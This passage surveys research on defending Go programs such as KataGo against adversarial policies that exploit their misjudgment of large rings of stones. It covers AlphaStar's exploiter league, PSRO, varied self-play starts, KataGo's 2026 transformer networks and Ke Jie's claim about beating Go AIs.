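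*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals et al., 2019) describes how DeepMind trained AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, in a league of main agents and two kinds of exploiter. Main exploiters train only to beat the current main agents, much like the adversaries against KataGo. League exploiters look for weaknesses shared by the whole league. The main agents train against all of them and against older versions of themselves. DeepMind also regularly reset the exploiters to an earlier starting point, which gave them a chance to find a different weakness. Such resets could help with a problem in Tseng and colleagues' experiment, where each adversary continued from the last one and kept attacking rings.

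AlphaStar was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players. That is good evidence of strength, but KataGo's rating was superhuman when the cyclic adversary beat it. For a comparable test, researchers would freeze AlphaStar and train a new adversary against it.

Policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, offer a more systematic way to build a population. (In this name, an oracle is a method for training a best response and has nothing to do with tables of true results.) Lanctot and colleagues introduced the method in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017). It starts with a small population and repeats these steps:

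1. Play the members against each other and record the average results.
2. Calculate the best mixture of members, as if no other strategies existed.
3. Train a new player to beat that mixture.
4. Add the new player to the population.

Rock-paper-scissors shows how the mixture develops:

| Population | Best mixture | New player | Exploitability of the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Always rock | Paper | 1 |
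| Rock, paper | Always paper | Scissors | 1 |
| Rock, paper, scissors | A third each | None gains | 0 |

Exploitability stays at its maximum until the last strategy is added, so early rounds can look like failures. Lanctot and colleagues tested the method on small grid games and a simple form of poker. In Go, step 3 would mean training a new adversary each time, which is the stage of Tseng and colleagues' procedure that needed so much compute. Their nine adversaries took an average of about 570 V100 days each, and nobody knows how many adversaries a full population would need.

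Varying the starting positions of self-play games adds variety with less computation. Trudeau and Bowling's Go-Exploit, a version of AlphaZero that starts many self-play games from stored positions, beat the standard version head to head, but they did not train adversaries against it. Its stored positions come from the program's own games and searches, so large rings would probably remain rare among them. KataGo's seeded games solve that problem, but only for errors that someone has already found. The variety of the seeds probably matters a great deal, since in Zahavy and colleagues' chess experiments AlphaZero solved far more unseen fortresses after training on many fortresses than after training on one.

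A method could also vary the training environment and the opponent together. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* describes MAESTRO, which chooses them as pairs because an environment may be difficult only against a particular opponent. For Go, this might mean pairing a ring position with an adversary that can exploit it.

Tseng and colleagues focus on reducing the compute needed to train an adversary. If it took much less, a developer could collect a far larger set of attacks, and the fast defence in their experiment suggests that the network could learn to counter them. They also suggest letting the program keep learning while an adversary trains against it, so that the adversary no longer faces a fixed opponent. This would not remove errors that the adversary can already exploit.

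### KataGo in 2026

KataGo has changed considerably since the last published attack. According to KataGo's *Distributed Training* page, version 1.17.0 added official support for transformer networks on 29 July 2026. The first transformers joined the main training run on 25 August, and one of them is now the strongest network with a reliable rating. An update from 15 September describes training as fast and healthy, but adds that the transformers are probably weaker than they should be because of training problems that the developers are trying to fix.

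None of these updates mentions a test against adversaries. The ratings come from more than two million games between KataGo networks. The developers include a variety of networks so that rock-paper-scissors effects do not distort the ratings, but this does not help if none of them can attack a ring. Replacing the convolutional network does not reliably repair the error either, since Tseng and colleagues' transformer and the mixed network in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* were still vulnerable.

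Wu gives the most direct account of the repair's progress in Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* (March 2026). He says that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the ring positions it used to misjudge, but calls the problem "still unsolved" as a research problem. The interviewer places the original attack only a year or two earlier, so the conversation may have taken place well before publication, and Wu may be describing an earlier network.

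Wu attributes the remaining errors to races between surrounded groups having too many variations to cover with examples. The groups can differ in the size of their eyes and in how many liberties they have, shared or unshared. A ko can affect the outcome, and three or four groups may be involved at once. If the network learns each combination more or less separately, some large ring with an unusual combination will still fool it. This fits the nine-round experiment, where small changes to the inner stones made the attack work again.

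No published attack appears to target a KataGo network newer than the one from May 2024. That network was not the strongest available even then, because KataGo had begun releasing a series of larger networks the same month. Tseng and colleagues did not test the larger networks, which would have required changes to their software. It is therefore unknown how much computation a new adversary would need to beat the 2026 transformers, or whether it would still attack rings of stones.

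A recent claim by the Chinese champion Ke Jie suggests that the weakness may persist, although it is testimony rather than a measurement. Ke has won eight world titles and lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017, as 羊城晚报 recalls. In August 2026, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (三言财经, 2026) reported his claim on a livestream that people can now beat top Go programs by pretending to be stupid. He said that when they play messy moves, the program follows along and slowly loses its advantage. He also said that this works even when the program receives a nine-stone handicap, and that he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo if he had known about it.

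Ke's description resembles the cyclic attack. He says people first used a very weak program to beat strong ones and then found that humans could do the same, and Pelrine had already won with a nine-stone handicap against him. But the report does not name a current program or version, give search settings, include game records or mention rings. Ke's claim about AlphaGo is plausible, since other programs built on similar methods had the weakness, but DeepMind never released AlphaGo for anyone to test. Foolish-looking moves alone are not enough to win, since Wang and colleagues' simplest programs played such moves and did badly once KataGo could search.
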